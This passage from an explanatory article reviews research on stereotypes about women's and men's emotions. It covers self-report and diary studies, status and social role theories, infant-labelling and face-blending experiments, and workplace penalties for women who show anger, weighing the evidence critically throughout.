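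Both sexes expressed more emotion with people they were close to, and the gap between women and men was about the same as with strangers. The researchers had also expected a larger gap with strangers, on the theory that men save their feelings for people they're close to. Women rated their conversations as more intimate than men did, and expressed more emotion as intimacy rose. When the researchers adjusted for intimacy, the difference in how intensely women and men felt their emotions disappeared.

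These are people's own ratings of how much emotion they showed, from a single question covering all emotions. Someone who sees herself as expressive may rate herself as expressive regardless of what her face shows.

People in most countries say they show less than they feel. Yeung, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?*, asked 12,549 people in 48 nations how often they felt and how often they expressed each of 30 emotions, on a scale from 1 (never) through 4 (a couple of times a week) to 9 (all the time). The average ratings across nations were 4.03 for feeling negative emotions and 3.61 for expressing them. The researchers report this gap as d = −0.60, compared with −0.24 for positive emotions. These d values compare two answers from the same people, so they aren't comparable with the differences between women and men above.

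The gap for negative emotions ranged from −0.13 in Ghana to −1.16 in Switzerland. It was larger in nations where people trust one another more, government works better, and people are healthier, better educated and richer. A second study of 19,690 people in 65 nations, with a shorter list of emotions that included fear, anger and sadness, found the same pattern. People who judge others' feelings by what they see will therefore tend to underestimate fear and sadness, probably more in Switzerland than in Ghana.

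Yeung and colleagues found that the gap did not depend on the share of women in a nation's sample, which ranged from 10% in the Netherlands to 84% in Croatia. If women held back far less than men, the samples with more women should have had smaller gaps. This is weak evidence, however, because the study did not compare women and men directly, and differences between the 48 countries could easily hide a modest difference between the sexes.

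### Why memories may absorb the stereotype

People don't keep a record of how often they feel tense, so when asked, they recall a few occasions, guess how typical those were, and fill in the rest from their general idea of what they're like. That idea may come partly from their gender. Stephanie Shields suggested in 1991 that a woman who is unsure how emotional she has been may reason that women are emotional, so she must be too, while a man reasons the opposite way. People have less need to guess shortly after an event, because they can still remember what happened and how it felt.

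This explanation predicts that women and men will differ in the emotions they remember but differ little or not at all in momentary reports. Barrett and colleagues found this pattern for sadness, anxiety and happiness. Two earlier studies by Barrett and a colleague, lasting two to three months, had similar results. If the explanation is right, questionnaires used to test the stereotype partly measure the stereotype itself.

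Barrett and colleagues also consider other explanations, one of which is that people use the scale differently in the two situations. When a woman answers a general questionnaire, she may compare herself with the average person, but when she rates one conversation, she may compare it with her own usual level. If a woman is usually twice as nervous as a man, both might still answer "2" after a typical conversation because it was normal for them, and the diary would not show a real difference. In that case, the questionnaires would be better evidence than the diaries.

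Another possibility is that women and men have similar feelings, but women pay more attention to them, think about them longer and talk about them more. This would lead women to remember more emotion even if the stereotype did not affect their memories.

The diary study can't show which explanation is right. Its questionnaires asked about life in general while its diaries covered a single week, so the two could differ because the week was unusual. A better test would ask people to recall the same week they had recorded, then check whether women remember more emotion than they recorded and men less. The study also had only 28 men and 42 women, which gives about an even chance of detecting a true sex difference of d = 0.5. A study that size would usually miss a difference of 0.25, the size found in the pandemic survey.

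In *Stereotypes of emotion in men and women*, a note to a later book, Barrett nevertheless makes the stronger claim that sex differences rarely, if ever, appear when people report their feelings in the moment, or when researchers measure facial muscles electrically instead of relying on an observer. This seems too strong even for the 1998 study, in which women reported more intense emotions right after their conversations.

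### Is the stereotype roughly accurate?

There is a reasonable case that the stereotype is accurate for fear and sadness. Women reported more negative emotion than men in all 24 countries in the pandemic survey, and more of the powerless emotions in ISEAR. Observers also see slightly more internalising emotion in girls, which memory bias can't easily explain, although the observers may have biases of their own. These findings also fit the 2025 analysis by Eagly and a co-author, in which people were right about the direction of most sex differences.

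Small differences in averages also matter more at the extremes. In the pandemic survey, 11% of women and 7% of men scored 4 or more out of 5 for negative emotion, so a group with equal numbers of each would have about 157 women with such scores for every 100 men. If people form their impressions mainly from their most distressed friends, they may notice a difference that would be hard to see between the average woman and the average man.

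The case is weaker for anger and pride. Men don't seem to feel more pride than women, and studies of anger reach conflicting results depending on their method and the participants' ages. The pandemic survey also weakens the broader belief that women feel more of most emotions, since women reported feeling less calm, content, relaxed and energetic than men. But calm is close to the opposite of anxiety, so this result partly repeats the finding on anxiety.

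The size of the difference also varies widely between countries. On the five-point scale for negative emotion, women scored 0.43 higher than men in Brazil but only 0.06 higher in South Korea, where the difference could be due to chance. A belief that women are much more anxious than men would be less wrong in Brazil than in South Korea. Wollast and colleagues found that two indices of gender inequality did not explain the variation between countries. Fischer and colleagues had similarly found that women's status explained little of such variation in ISEAR.

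The survey also can't show why women were more anxious. During the pandemic, women in many countries took on more of the extra childcare and housework, which may have caused some of their additional anxiety.

With the difference found in the survey, someone who guessed that a randomly chosen woman had felt worse that week than a randomly chosen man would be right only about 57 times in 100.

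## Why are these emotions, and not others, tied to each sex?

Psychologists have three main explanations. The accuracy explanation is that people have noticed real differences. Women's somewhat higher scores for anxiety and sadness could explain why people assign those emotions to women, but women and men report about the same amount of pride, and people still assign pride to men. The status explanation is that people expect anger and pride from anyone with power, and assume that men have more power. Social role theory holds that people infer what women and men are like from the work they see each sex do. Adams and colleagues add that the link between men and anger also comes from the physical likeness between male faces and angry ones, which doesn't depend on behaviour.

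### Why people expect the boss to be angry

The status explanation builds on appraisal theories, in which a person's emotion depends on how they interpret an event. An important part of the interpretation is who caused it:

| Who caused it? | Bad event | Good event |
|---|---|---|
| I did | Guilt | Pride |
| Someone else did | Anger | Appreciation |
| No one did | Sadness | No particular emotion |

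Power matters too. Adams and colleagues report that some theorists think anger requires "power potential", roughly the ability to do something about the wrong. Someone without it is more likely to feel helpless, and people associate helplessness with sadness.

Tiedens, Ellsworth and Mesquita (2000), in *Sentimental Stereotypes*, argue that people use status to guess who caused an event. People assume that those with high status are more capable, so they credit a boss with successes and blame an assistant for failures. They therefore expect the boss to be proud of a success and angry about a failure. They expect the assistant to be grateful for a success and guilty about a failure, or sad if the assistant decides that the failure was nobody's fault.

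To test this, the researchers gave 40 people in a business school lounge a story about an advertising executive and his assistant, who drive to a meeting in separate cars and get separated in traffic. One arrives on time, but the slides are in the other's car, and they lose the client. In a second version the two men swap parts, so differences in what each man did can't explain the results. Another 40 people read a story in which the pair win a client. Participants rated how strongly each man would feel each emotion, from 1 (not at all) to 11 (extremely).

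| Story | Emotion | Executive | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lose the client | Anger | 10.23 | 6.64 |
| They lose the client | Sadness | 6.31 | 8.26 |
| They lose the client | Guilt | 6.77 | 8.36 |
| They win a client | Pride | 8.60 | 7.78 |
| They win a client | Appreciation | 7.60 | 8.48 |

The gap for anger is more than four times the gap for pride, so the evidence that people link status with anger is much stronger.

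People also infer status from emotion. The researchers gave people at an airport the stories without job titles, described how each man felt, and asked which was the executive. When one man was angry and the other sad and a little guilty, 32 of 37 people chose the angry man. When one was proud and the other appreciative, 26 of 34 chose the proud one.

In the last study, the two men had equal rank, but only one had the technical skills this client needed. Participants expected the skilled man to be angrier than his colleague (9.23 against 6.00) and less sad (6.00 against 8.00). This supports the idea that status affects which emotions people expect through assumptions about ability.

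The evidence about blame is weaker. Participants did not clearly expect the executive to blame the assistant more than the assistant blamed him, and few thought that either man would decide it was nobody's fault, the interpretation that should lead to sadness. Ellsworth and colleagues suggest that people may have based their answers on how they had seen bosses and assistants behave, without reasoning about blame.

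The researchers thought fear might also go with low status, because people who depend on others have less control and so less certainty, but participants didn't rate fear. They also suggested that stereotypes about women's and men's emotions may really be stereotypes about low and high status. The experiment couldn't show this because all the characters were men.

When the two men were equal in both rank and skill, participants expected both to be fairly angry (about 8) and not very sad (under 6). The researchers concluded that people treat high status as the norm, but the characters were called Don and Andy, and people may instead expect anger from men by default.

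### Inferring emotions from work

Social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed, starts from the fact that people mostly see each other in roles. Someone who sees a person studying in a library takes them for a student, and may then assume they are hardworking. In the same way, people who mostly see women looking after others come to think of women as caring.

Eagly and colleagues distinguish two ways in which women's and men's jobs differ. Men hold more of the positions with high pay and authority. The kinds of work also differ, with women more common in jobs that involve social skills and helping others, and men in jobs that involve competition or physical strength. At least half of American workers would have to swap jobs to even this out. Anger and pride would fit the belief that men are in charge, and sympathy the belief that women are carers. Northwestern University's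 *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* also traces the image of men as bold to jobs such as firefighter, police officer and soldier, which may be why people expect men not to be afraid.

People seem to expect those who care for others to be more fearful. The reason is less obvious, since a nurse or a parent often has to stay calm while someone else panics. In *The influence of gender, social roles, and facial appearance on perceived emotionality*, Hess, Thibault and colleagues (2010) invented an alien society called Deluvia, where a third gender, the caregivers, brings up all the children, and men and women have the same roles. Participants expected the caregivers to show more fear, sadness and surprise, and less anger, contempt and disgust. Gender itself had no effect on their expectations.

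This is good evidence that a role can produce the stereotyped pattern, and unlike most research on social role theory, it concerns emotions. It doesn't rule out the status explanation, because participants may have assumed that caregivers have low status. It also shows only that people can reason from roles when learning about an unfamiliar society. They may find it harder to set aside beliefs about real women and men that they have held since childhood.

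### Could people just be right?

If the stereotypes reflect real differences between the sexes, they should match those differences for each emotion. They roughly do for sadness and fear. In *Personality traits across countries*, women scored 0.10 to 0.54 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings, in all 22 countries. But neuroticism includes irritability, so these scores don't support the belief that men are angrier. A bigger problem for this explanation is that men and women report equal pride.

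The accuracy explanation can also be true alongside either of the others. Ellsworth and colleagues describe earlier research in which people with high status felt more anger and pride, and people with low status felt more sadness, guilt and appreciation, even when the researchers had assigned status at random. If men have high status more often, people could correctly see more anger in men, although status would be the cause. Eagly similarly says that stereotypes in general "are not fiction" and reflect what people see every day.

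### What do people expect of a woman in charge?

The explanations make different predictions about people whose position is unusual for their sex, and about countries:

| Case | Status | Social roles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman executive | People expect as much anger as from a male executive | People expect more anger than from women in caring jobs | People expect what they have seen of women executives |
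| A man who looks after children | People expect sadness only if they see the job as low-status | People expect more fear and sadness than from other men | People expect what they have seen of such men |
| Differences between countries | Stereotypes are weaker where women have more power | Stereotypes are weaker where women and men do similar work | Stereotypes are stronger where women and men feel or behave more differently |

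Psychologists tested the case of the woman executive by timing 73 American students as they sorted photographs of faces by sex. Each face was angry, happy or neutral, and the word "Assistant" or "Executive" appeared before it. Students are slower when an expression doesn't fit what they expect. In an earlier experiment without job titles, 86 students took longer to classify angry women than happy or neutral women, and longer to classify happy men than angry men.

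Students were slower to classify angry women executives than happy or neutral ones. If anger simply goes with status, the title "Executive" should have made angry women easier to classify. When the title was "Assistant", a woman's expression did not affect the students' speed. For men, the effect of the expression did not depend on the title.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the status explanation, in which gender matters only as a sign of status. It isn't conclusive, since the combined effect of title, sex and expression only just reached statistical significance. The students might also have paid less attention to the assistants' feelings, which would hide any effect of expression. The experiment left out fear, sadness and pride, and used only white faces.

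A 1997 study by Maybury, which Adams and colleagues cite, gives contrary evidence. People judged anger to be more appropriate in high-status employees than in others, whether the employees were women or men. But Maybury measured what people consider appropriate, while the timing experiment measured what they expect to see, and someone could accept a woman executive's anger and still be surprised by it.

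### Do the beliefs differ between countries?

The widest evidence comes from a multinational study that Nater and colleagues announced in January 2026, which compared polls from 1995 and 2023. It measured beliefs about traits such as assertiveness, ambition, warmth and kindness, not about emotions such as fear or anger. It is therefore a good test of social role theory, but only indirect evidence about why people assign particular emotions to each sex.

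The belief that women are the more caring sex was stronger in nations where more women work in care, service and teaching, as social role theory predicts. The results fit the status explanation less well. Where women had more political power and headed more government agencies, people did not see them as any more assertive or ambitious, and saw them as even more caring. The researchers think this is probably because women tend to head agencies for families and children rather than finance or defence. A comparison between nations also can't rule out the reverse, that stereotypes steer women into caring jobs.

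Theorists also disagree about whether gender differences should be larger in more equal or less equal countries. *Gendered Self-Views Across 62 Countries* (2023) contrasts social role theory, which predicts that women and men will describe themselves more differently in less equal countries, with theories that predict the opposite because people in more equal countries are freer to develop in their own way. *Linking gender differences with gender equality*, a literature review, reports that personality differences are often larger in more equal countries, but that the gap in neuroticism does not depend on equality. The neuroticism finding agrees with Fischer and colleagues' work on remembered emotions, in which women's status explained little.

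Beliefs about how men should behave also vary. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (2024), which covers 62 nations, found that people in collectivistic nations, where the group counts for more than the individual, want men to be relatively more caring than people in individualistic nations do. But some rules for men seem to be shared by very different nations. *How Women and Men Should (Not) Be* found that people in all seven nations it covers, which differ widely in gender equality, thought men should be ambitious and not weak or naive (4,327 people took part). If people see fear and sadness as signs of weakness, such rules could help explain why they expect men to hide these emotions.

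The broadest evidence on beliefs about emotions themselves is still the adjective study by Williams and Best, in which participants associated "fearful" and "emotional" with women. Some of its data date from around 1977, and *Towards Gender Harmony Dataset* points out that its measures of caring and assertiveness were not strictly tested to confirm that they work the same way in every country. Most of the more detailed studies of emotion beliefs come from the United States and Europe, so they can't show whether people in Ghana or South Korea, for example, link anger with men as strongly as Americans do.

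### Have they weakened?

The belief that women are more emotional did not weaken between 1995 and 2000, the years for which the same question is available. In Gallup's *Americans See Women as Emotional and Affectionate, Men As More Aggressive*, 88% of Americans said in 1995 that "emotional" was more true of women, and 90% said so in 2000. The belief was stronger among people under 30, who chose women over men by 95 points, than among those 65 and over, who did so by 77 points. Gallup's interviewers did not offer "equally true" as an answer, which probably raised all these figures.

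Courage, the trait in these polls most closely related to fear, became more strongly associated with men. In 1950, 35% of Americans thought men were more courageous and 33% thought women were. By 2000 the figures were 50% and 27%.

Eagly and colleagues combined seven decades of American polls, which seem to show a much larger change but covered different traits. Among people who saw a difference, the share who chose women as the more communal sex rose from 54% in 1946 to 97% in 2018. The 1946 poll covered being unselfish, being polite and handling people well, while the 2018 poll covered being affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional. "Emotional" was in only five of the 16 polls, the earliest from 1989, and "proud" was in only one. The rise was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for changes in polling method.

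Wang and Guan (2024) reviewed the research in *Change and Continuity in Gender Stereotypes* and concluded that most studies find gender stereotypes changing, mainly because people now see women as more assertive. Many of these studies ask people to rate a typical woman or man of 1950, today or 2050, so they measure beliefs about change, which may be wrong. Other studies compare answers given in different years. In 1.4 million American responses, stereotypes linking men with science and careers weakened by 13% to 19% between 2007 and 2018, but a comparison of trait ratings from 1983 and 2014 found almost no change.

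None of these comparisons tracks beliefs about sadness or anger. The nearest measure for anger is the share of Americans who told Gallup that "aggressive" describes men better than women, which fell from 74% in 1995 to 68% in 2000. But aggression is a behaviour, and people can be angry without being aggressive. Researchers could measure any change directly by asking a new sample the questions about 19 emotions that Plant and colleagues used in 2000.

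## Do the beliefs change what people see in a face or hear in a cry?

Someone who expects women to be sad might see sadness in a woman's face and anger in the same expression on a man. The cleanest test is to show everyone the same person and change only what they believe about that person's sex. This is hard with adults, whose faces usually reveal their sex, but easy with babies.

### One baby, two names

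Condry and Condry (1976), in *Sex Differences*, showed 204 people a film of one infant and told half of them it was a boy and half it was a girl. A teaching summary on Lectio, a Danish school website, describes the method in more detail. The raters were 159 women and 45 men, all students at two New York universities. They watched a nine-month-old react to a teddy bear, a doll, a jack-in-the-box and an unpleasant buzzer, and rated the baby's pleasure, anger and fear. Half of the questionnaires named the baby David and half named it Dana.

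The name made no real difference to the ratings for the bear, the doll or the buzzer. But when the jack-in-the-box sprang open, students were more likely to see fear in Dana and anger in David.

Some later accounts of such experiments describe sadness where the Condrys reported fear. Barrett, for example, writes that children shown a photo of a crying infant tend to see anger if they think it is a boy and sadness if they think it is a girl. The Condrys' raters were adults watching a film, and they had no scale for sadness, so the 1976 result concerns fear.

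The ratings also depended on the rater's own sex and experience with young children, not only on the label. Araujo, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Can gender categorization influence the perception of animated virtual humans?*, describe the main finding as women seeing more emotion in the baby with the girl's name, and men in the baby with the boy's name. This differs from the usual summary, "fear in girls, anger in boys", though both could be true of the same data.

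Later studies have not replicated the fear and anger result. *Gender Label and Perceived Infant Emotionality* (Steuer, Bode and colleagues, 2010) used nearly the same procedure, and participants rated the "boy" and the "girl" alike. Women tended to see fear and men tended to see anger, whichever label they had read. *Sex Role Type as a Predictor of Gender Stereotype Use* (Miller, 2015), a master's thesis, used a video of a baby crying after a fright and also found no effect of the label. Miller had expected the effect to depend on how masculine or feminine participants considered themselves, but it didn't. FORRT's *Sex Differences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts and no successes, but two of the three are the same paper by Steuer and colleagues.

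Araujo and colleagues replaced the filmed baby with a computer-animated one, which played with a ball, crawled away from a toy unicorn and watched a jack-in-the-box open. They analysed ratings from 145 people, who scored each emotion from 0 to 10. The table gives averages over the three scenes.

| Raters | Emotion | Baby with a girl's name | Baby with a boy's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Pleasure | 5.18 | 4.40 |
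| Women | Anger | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Women | Fear | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Men | Pleasure | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| Men | Anger | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Men | Fear | 0.98 | 1.85 |

Men saw more of every emotion when the baby had a boy's name, and women did when it had a girl's name. For individual emotions, the only clear difference between the names was that men saw more fear in the boy, contrary to the stereotype. The researchers kept the baby's face almost still because they worried that an animated expression would look strange, so raters had little expression to judge. A third group saw the same baby without a name, and most thought it was a boy.

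The 1976 experiment therefore seems a poor basis for the claim that people see fear in girls and anger in boys. Its effect appeared with one infant and one of four toys. The infant's reaction to the jack-in-the-box may have been unusually hard to read, which would give the label more influence, or the result may have been partly due to chance. Students' beliefs may also have changed between 1976 and 2010, but Americans' belief that women are more emotional was still very strong in 2000.

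Plant and colleagues found a narrower effect in the last study of *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions*, where expectant parents watched a video of an infant whose expression could have been anger or sadness. Only men who held strong gender stereotypes interpreted it in the stereotyped way. This partly supports the idea that beliefs shape perception, but if they do, women with strong stereotypes should have shown the effect too. An effect found in one subgroup is also more likely to be a fluke than one found in the whole sample.

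### What people hear in a cry

Reby, Levréro and colleagues (2016), in *Sex stereotypes influence adults' perception of babies' cries*, recorded 15 boys and 13 girls, about four months old, crying at bath time. The average pitch was 443 hertz for the boys and 454 for the girls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A statistical procedure using 15 features of the sound identified the baby's sex 53% of the time, about as well as guessing.

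Adults judge a baby's sex by the pitch of its cry. Researchers used software to change a cry's pitch and leave the rest of the sound alone. Listeners took the baby for a boy 82% of the time when the pitch was 310 hertz, and for a girl equally often when it was 570 hertz. They were applying to babies a sex difference in pitch that appears only at puberty.

To find out whether this belief about voices affects how people hear emotion, the researchers told 36 students that all the babies were boys and 41 that all were girls, then asked them to rate the discomfort in the cries. With natural cries, the label had no effect. With the altered cries, women still rated both alike, but men heard more discomfort when they thought the baby was a boy, especially in low-pitched cries. The researchers suggest that men expect boys to have deep voices, so a cry that sounds normal for a girl sounds strained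 for a boy.

This explanation is plausible but rests on 17 men, only six of whom thought they were hearing boys. The statistics for the men also seem to overstate the certainty of the result. The test has 406 degrees of freedom, which is 17 men times 24 cries, minus two, so it seems to count each man's 24 ratings as if they came from 24 different men. With six men in a group, one or two who gave high ratings could account for much of the gap. The students rated only discomfort, so the experiment can't show whether people hear anger in boys and fear or sadness in girls.

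### Between sad and angry

With adults, researchers usually compare photographs of women and men making the same expression. In another study by Plant and colleagues, participants rated faces that mixed anger and sadness as sadder and less angry when they were women's than when they were men's. Even when a woman posed only anger, participants saw a mixture of anger and sadness.

Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026), in *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, measured the point at which viewers stop seeing sadness in a face and start seeing anger. They blended an angry and a sad photograph of the same person by computer in eleven steps, from 100% sadness to 100% anger. Ninety-one people, mostly women students in Berlin, saw either 110 images of men or 110 images of women, and had two seconds to press "anger" or "sadness" for each.

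Near either end of such a series, an extra 10% of anger makes little difference, but in the middle it can change the answer from "sadness" to "anger". People were equally likely to give either answer at 53% anger for men's faces and 57% for women's, so a man's face needed slightly less anger before people called it angry. People also responded faster to men's faces when there was a lot of anger in them, and to women's faces when there was a lot of sadness.

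The shift is about four points on a scale of 100. Both tipping points lie between the 50% and 60% images, so the most common answer was probably the same for women and men at all eleven steps. By a rough calculation from the published confidence interval, the true shift could be anywhere from one to seven points.

In the second study, 447 paid British participants each rated a single face online on several emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (to a large extent). Each person saw only one image, so nobody could compare a man with a woman and guess the purpose. When the image showed little anger, participants rated men's faces as angrier than women's. The gap shrank as the anger grew, and at 100% anger the women looked slightly angrier, though that reversal could be chance. Women's faces looked sadder than men's at the sad end of the range but less sad at the angry end.

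Averaged over all the images, these gaps are small, about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, but gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. The published slopes imply that, for a purely sad expression, people saw nearly one point more anger in a man's face than in a woman's, and over one and a half points more sadness in the woman's. The standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.7 points, so the gaps are roughly half a standard deviation for anger and one for sadness, which is large for this field.

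Every image mixed anger and sadness, so the images with weak anger also showed strong sadness. The finding that men look angrier at low levels of anger is therefore largely about sad men, and it might not hold for people who are mildly annoyed and not at all sad.

The second study's results could simply reflect how the people in its photographs posed, and this is hard to rule out. The study used photographs of only four men and four women, and the researchers did not check beforehand that the men's and women's original expressions were equally strong. If the four men happened to pose less distinct expressions than the four women, their sad faces would look less sad and more angry, and their angry faces would look less angry and sadder, which is the pattern the researchers found. The first study is less exposed to this problem because it used ten men and ten women.

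### Do men's faces simply look angrier?

People might also see more anger in men because of the shape of men's faces. In an angry expression the brows come down, the lips tighten and the jaw juts forward. Men on average have lower and heavier brows, thinner lips and squarer jaws than women, so a man's face at rest looks a little like an angry one. Women's faces tend to be rounder with higher brows, which makes them look more like happy or frightened faces. Adams and colleagues argue that some of what psychologists have called a learned stereotype comes from this resemblance.

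The best evidence that men's and women's faces resemble different emotional expressions comes from computer models. Zebrowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise emotional expressions, and then gave it neutral faces. Men's faces activated its output for anger more than women's faces did, and women's faces activated its output for surprise more. The program had learned nothing about gender stereotypes, so the resemblance must be in the faces. When the researchers controlled for this resemblance, people's stereotyped judgements of the faces became weaker.

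Expressions can also affect whether people see a face as male or female. When Hess and colleagues put expressions on androgynous faces, people tended to classify the angry faces as male, and faces with a happy mouth and fearful eyes as female.

To test this account against stereotyping, a researcher has to separate a face's shape from its sex. In their study of the invented society of Deluvia, Hess and colleagues also varied how dominant the inhabitants' faces looked. People expected Deluvians with dominant faces to show more anger, disgust and contempt, and less fear, sadness, happiness and surprise, whether they were men, women or caregivers. Face shape therefore had an effect beyond that of social role. The experiment measured what people expected the Deluvians to show, not how people read an actual expression.

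A more direct test shows the same face with a man's or a woman's hairstyle, so that it looks like a man or a woman. If people see anger in men because they expect it, the face should look angrier with a man's hairstyle. Hess and colleagues found the opposite in 2005. The same angry face looked angrier with a woman's hairstyle, and the same smile looked happier with a man's.

Adams and colleagues attribute this to shifting standards. People call a woman tall if she is tall for a woman, and they may call a woman very angry if she looks angry for a woman. This could also explain why a baby's cry sounds more distressed to men who believe it is a boy's, and why women's faces caught up with men's at full anger in the 2026 experiment. Adams and colleagues cite a similar result for couples. During a dispute, husbands saw hostility when their wives did not smile, while wives took their husbands' blank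 expressions as a sign of love.

The idea of shifting standards is hard to test because almost any result fits it. Expecting anger can make a man's face look angrier, but it can also make it look less angry because the viewer has already allowed for it. To be testable, the idea needs a rule for when each will happen. Mauersberger and colleagues' data hint that expectations pull perception towards the stereotype when an expression is unclear and push it away when the expression is strong. Nobody has yet tested this rule using one set of faces with two hairstyles across the whole range from sad to angry, which would also remove the effect of face shape.

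The 2026 experiment's researchers predicted a lower tipping point for men on either account. The experiment can't separate the two accounts, because its male and female images showed different people with differently shaped faces. Comparisons between photographs of women and men generally have the same problem. The hairstyle result and the failed baby experiments together suggest that face shape causes much of the effect that people attribute to stereotypes. But it probably doesn't cause all of it, since the stereotyped judgements in Zebrowitz and colleagues' study weakened but didn't disappear.

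### From the expression to the person

People also use an expression to judge what someone is like, so a small misreading of a face can affect that judgment. Mauersberger and colleagues asked participants to rate the same faces for dominance, warmth and ability to lead. The angrier a face looked to them, the more dominant and the less friendly they thought the person was. Participants judged women to be friendlier than men, but this gap shrank and was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for how angry and how sad each face had seemed. Participants may have thought the women friendlier mainly because they saw less anger in them.

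The researchers also report that looking angry made men, but not women, seem better leaders. The evidence for this difference is weak. Perceived leadership rose by 0.23 points for each point of perceived anger in men and by 0.09 points in women, but the difference between the slopes was not reliable. A clear effect in men and an unclear one in women is not good evidence that the effect differs by gender.

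Viewers can read an expression correctly and still disagree about its cause. In *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day*, Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) showed 48 students 32 faces with moderately strong expressions of sadness, fear, anger or disgust. Each face had a sentence under it that explained the expression, such as "Got yelled at by the boss" or "Attended the funeral of a grandparent". The students then saw the faces again without the sentences and quickly judged whether each person was "emotional" or "having a bad day".

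The students had a reason for every expression, but they still chose "emotional" more often for women than for men. For each emotion, each student made eight judgements of women's faces and eight of men's, and chose "emotional" an average of 4.07 times for the women (51%) and 3.46 times for the men (43%). Female and male students answered alike. The gap appeared for sadness, fear and anger but not for disgust, though the evidence that it differs between emotions is weak.

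Barrett and Bliss-Moreau checked whether the students had simply forgotten the reasons given for the women's expressions, but the students remembered the sentences paired with women's faces at least as well as those paired with men's. The students also had to pick out the face they had seen from a pair in which the other face showed a stronger version of the same expression. They made no more mistakes with women's faces than with men's, so they probably hadn't seen the women's expressions as more intense. In the blending experiments, by contrast, people did see different amounts of emotion in women and men.

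Barrett and Bliss-Moreau ran a second experiment with 46 students to find out whether face shape was responsible. Half of the faces were androgynous blends of a man and a woman, with a masculine or feminine hairstyle added. The hairstyles only partly worked, because people found the blended "men" more feminine than real men. The psychologists therefore sorted the faces by how feminine a separate group of raters found them. The students called the feminine-looking faces "emotional" 52% of the time and the masculine-looking ones 45%. The psychologists think people may treat feminine features as a sign of an emotional nature, as they do with baby-like features, or may look for a cause in the person when they see an emotional woman and in the situation when they see an emotional man. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

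The choice of words is a weakness in both experiments. "Emotional" and "having a bad day" are not opposites, since someone can be both. Americans also strongly associate "emotional" with women, so a student pressing a key as fast as possible might choose it for a woman's face out of habit, without having any theory about why people get upset.

However, other studies support the result with different methods. In Shields and Crowley (1996), people read about someone who reacted emotionally to the theft of their car. They attributed the reaction to the situation if the owner was a man and to character if the owner was a woman. In *Can an angry woman get ahead?* (Brescoll and Uhlmann, 2008), people attributed a woman's anger to her being "an angry person" and a man's to outside circumstances, a judgement that can lower a woman's status and pay. This bias disappeared when people were given an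 outside reason for the anger.

Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's students were also given reasons for the emotions, and the bias remained. But someone watching one job interview has time to take in one explanation, while the students had to match 32 faces with 32 sentences they had seen for three seconds at a time. If this explains the different results, the bias should be strongest when people judge quickly and know little about the person, such as when they pass a stranger shouting into a phone.

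Even in those conditions the effect is modest. With a gap of eight percentage points, people who judged 100 upset women and 100 upset men would call about 51 of the women and 43 of the men emotional. Mauersberger and colleagues point out that spontaneous expressions are usually much weaker and more mixed than the posed ones in most experiments, so the middle of the range, where small differences change the answer, may be the most relevant to daily life. But people outside a laboratory can also use the voice, the words and the events to judge, and they usually know the person.

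## What happens to women who show anger and men who show sadness?

People who decide that a woman is angry by nature may pay her less or promote someone else. These penalties could also keep the stereotype going, even if women and men felt equal amounts of anger.

### How a penalty could keep a stereotype alive

Suppose that in an office of 100 women and 100 men, 40 of each get angry with a colleague in a given month. The women have learned that people think less of an angry woman, so half of the angry women hide it, compared with a quarter of the angry men. Their colleagues see 20 angry women and 30 angry men, and reasonably conclude that men get angry more often. A woman who loses her temper then seems more unusual, so she is more likely to be penalized, and women who see this become more careful to hide their own anger. The same process could hide men's sadness.

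Some evidence suggests that women hide anger. *The Anger Gap* draws on several earlier studies in which women expressed less anger than they felt, and takes its name from that difference. Workers with little power seem to hide anger too. A 2004 analysis of 320 angry incidents at work, taken from a 1996 American survey, found that high-status workers reported feeling less anger than low-status workers but were three times as likely to show it.

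This process works only if women lose more than men by showing anger, or expect to. If everyone loses equally, people will show less anger at work, but anger will seem no more typical of men. An experiment that finds only that people dislike angry women is therefore not enough evidence, because they may dislike angry men just as much. Women who wrongly expect a penalty will still hide their anger, so the habit could outlast the penalty.

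### Where the claim comes from

People who read about an angry man and a sad man usually guess that the angry one is the boss, as Ellsworth and colleagues found in their advertising executive study. Larissa Tiedens, who led that research, then asked whether people also think an angry man deserves a higher position. Researchers distinguish inferring status, which is guessing that someone has it, from conferring status, which is giving it to him. Someone can infer that an angry man is the boss without wanting him to be.

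In one of four studies Tiedens published in 2001, 91 business students watched a video of a job interview. The male applicant described something that had gone wrong in his last job and said it had made him either angry or sad. Students liked the sad applicant more and were more willing to hire him. But they thought the angry applicant was more competent, gave him more status and would have paid him more.

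Brescoll and Uhlmann used similar interviews in *Can an angry woman get ahead?*, with women applicants as well as men. In Study 1, 69 people rated how much status the applicant deserved, on a scale up to 11. The angry man scored higher than the sad man (6.47 against 4.05), but the angry woman scored lower than the sad woman (3.75 against 5.02). In a later study, women got less status if they showed anger than if they showed no emotion, whether they were a chief executive or a trainee.

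Brescoll and Uhlmann attribute the difference to people's habit of blaming a man's anger on events and a woman's on her character. An employer who thinks a woman is angry by nature will expect more outbursts. In Study 3, the gap between the man and the woman disappeared when participants heard an outside reason for the anger. This supports the explanation, but giving a reason is an unfair remedy, since a woman would have to justify her anger when a man would not.

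Each average in Study 1 comes from only about 17 people. In later research with a very similar scale, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. With that much spread, the gap of 2.72 between the angry man and the angry woman is too large to put down to chance, but the gap of 0.97 between the sad man and the sad woman could be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that people punish men for sadness.

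### Does anger raise anyone's status?

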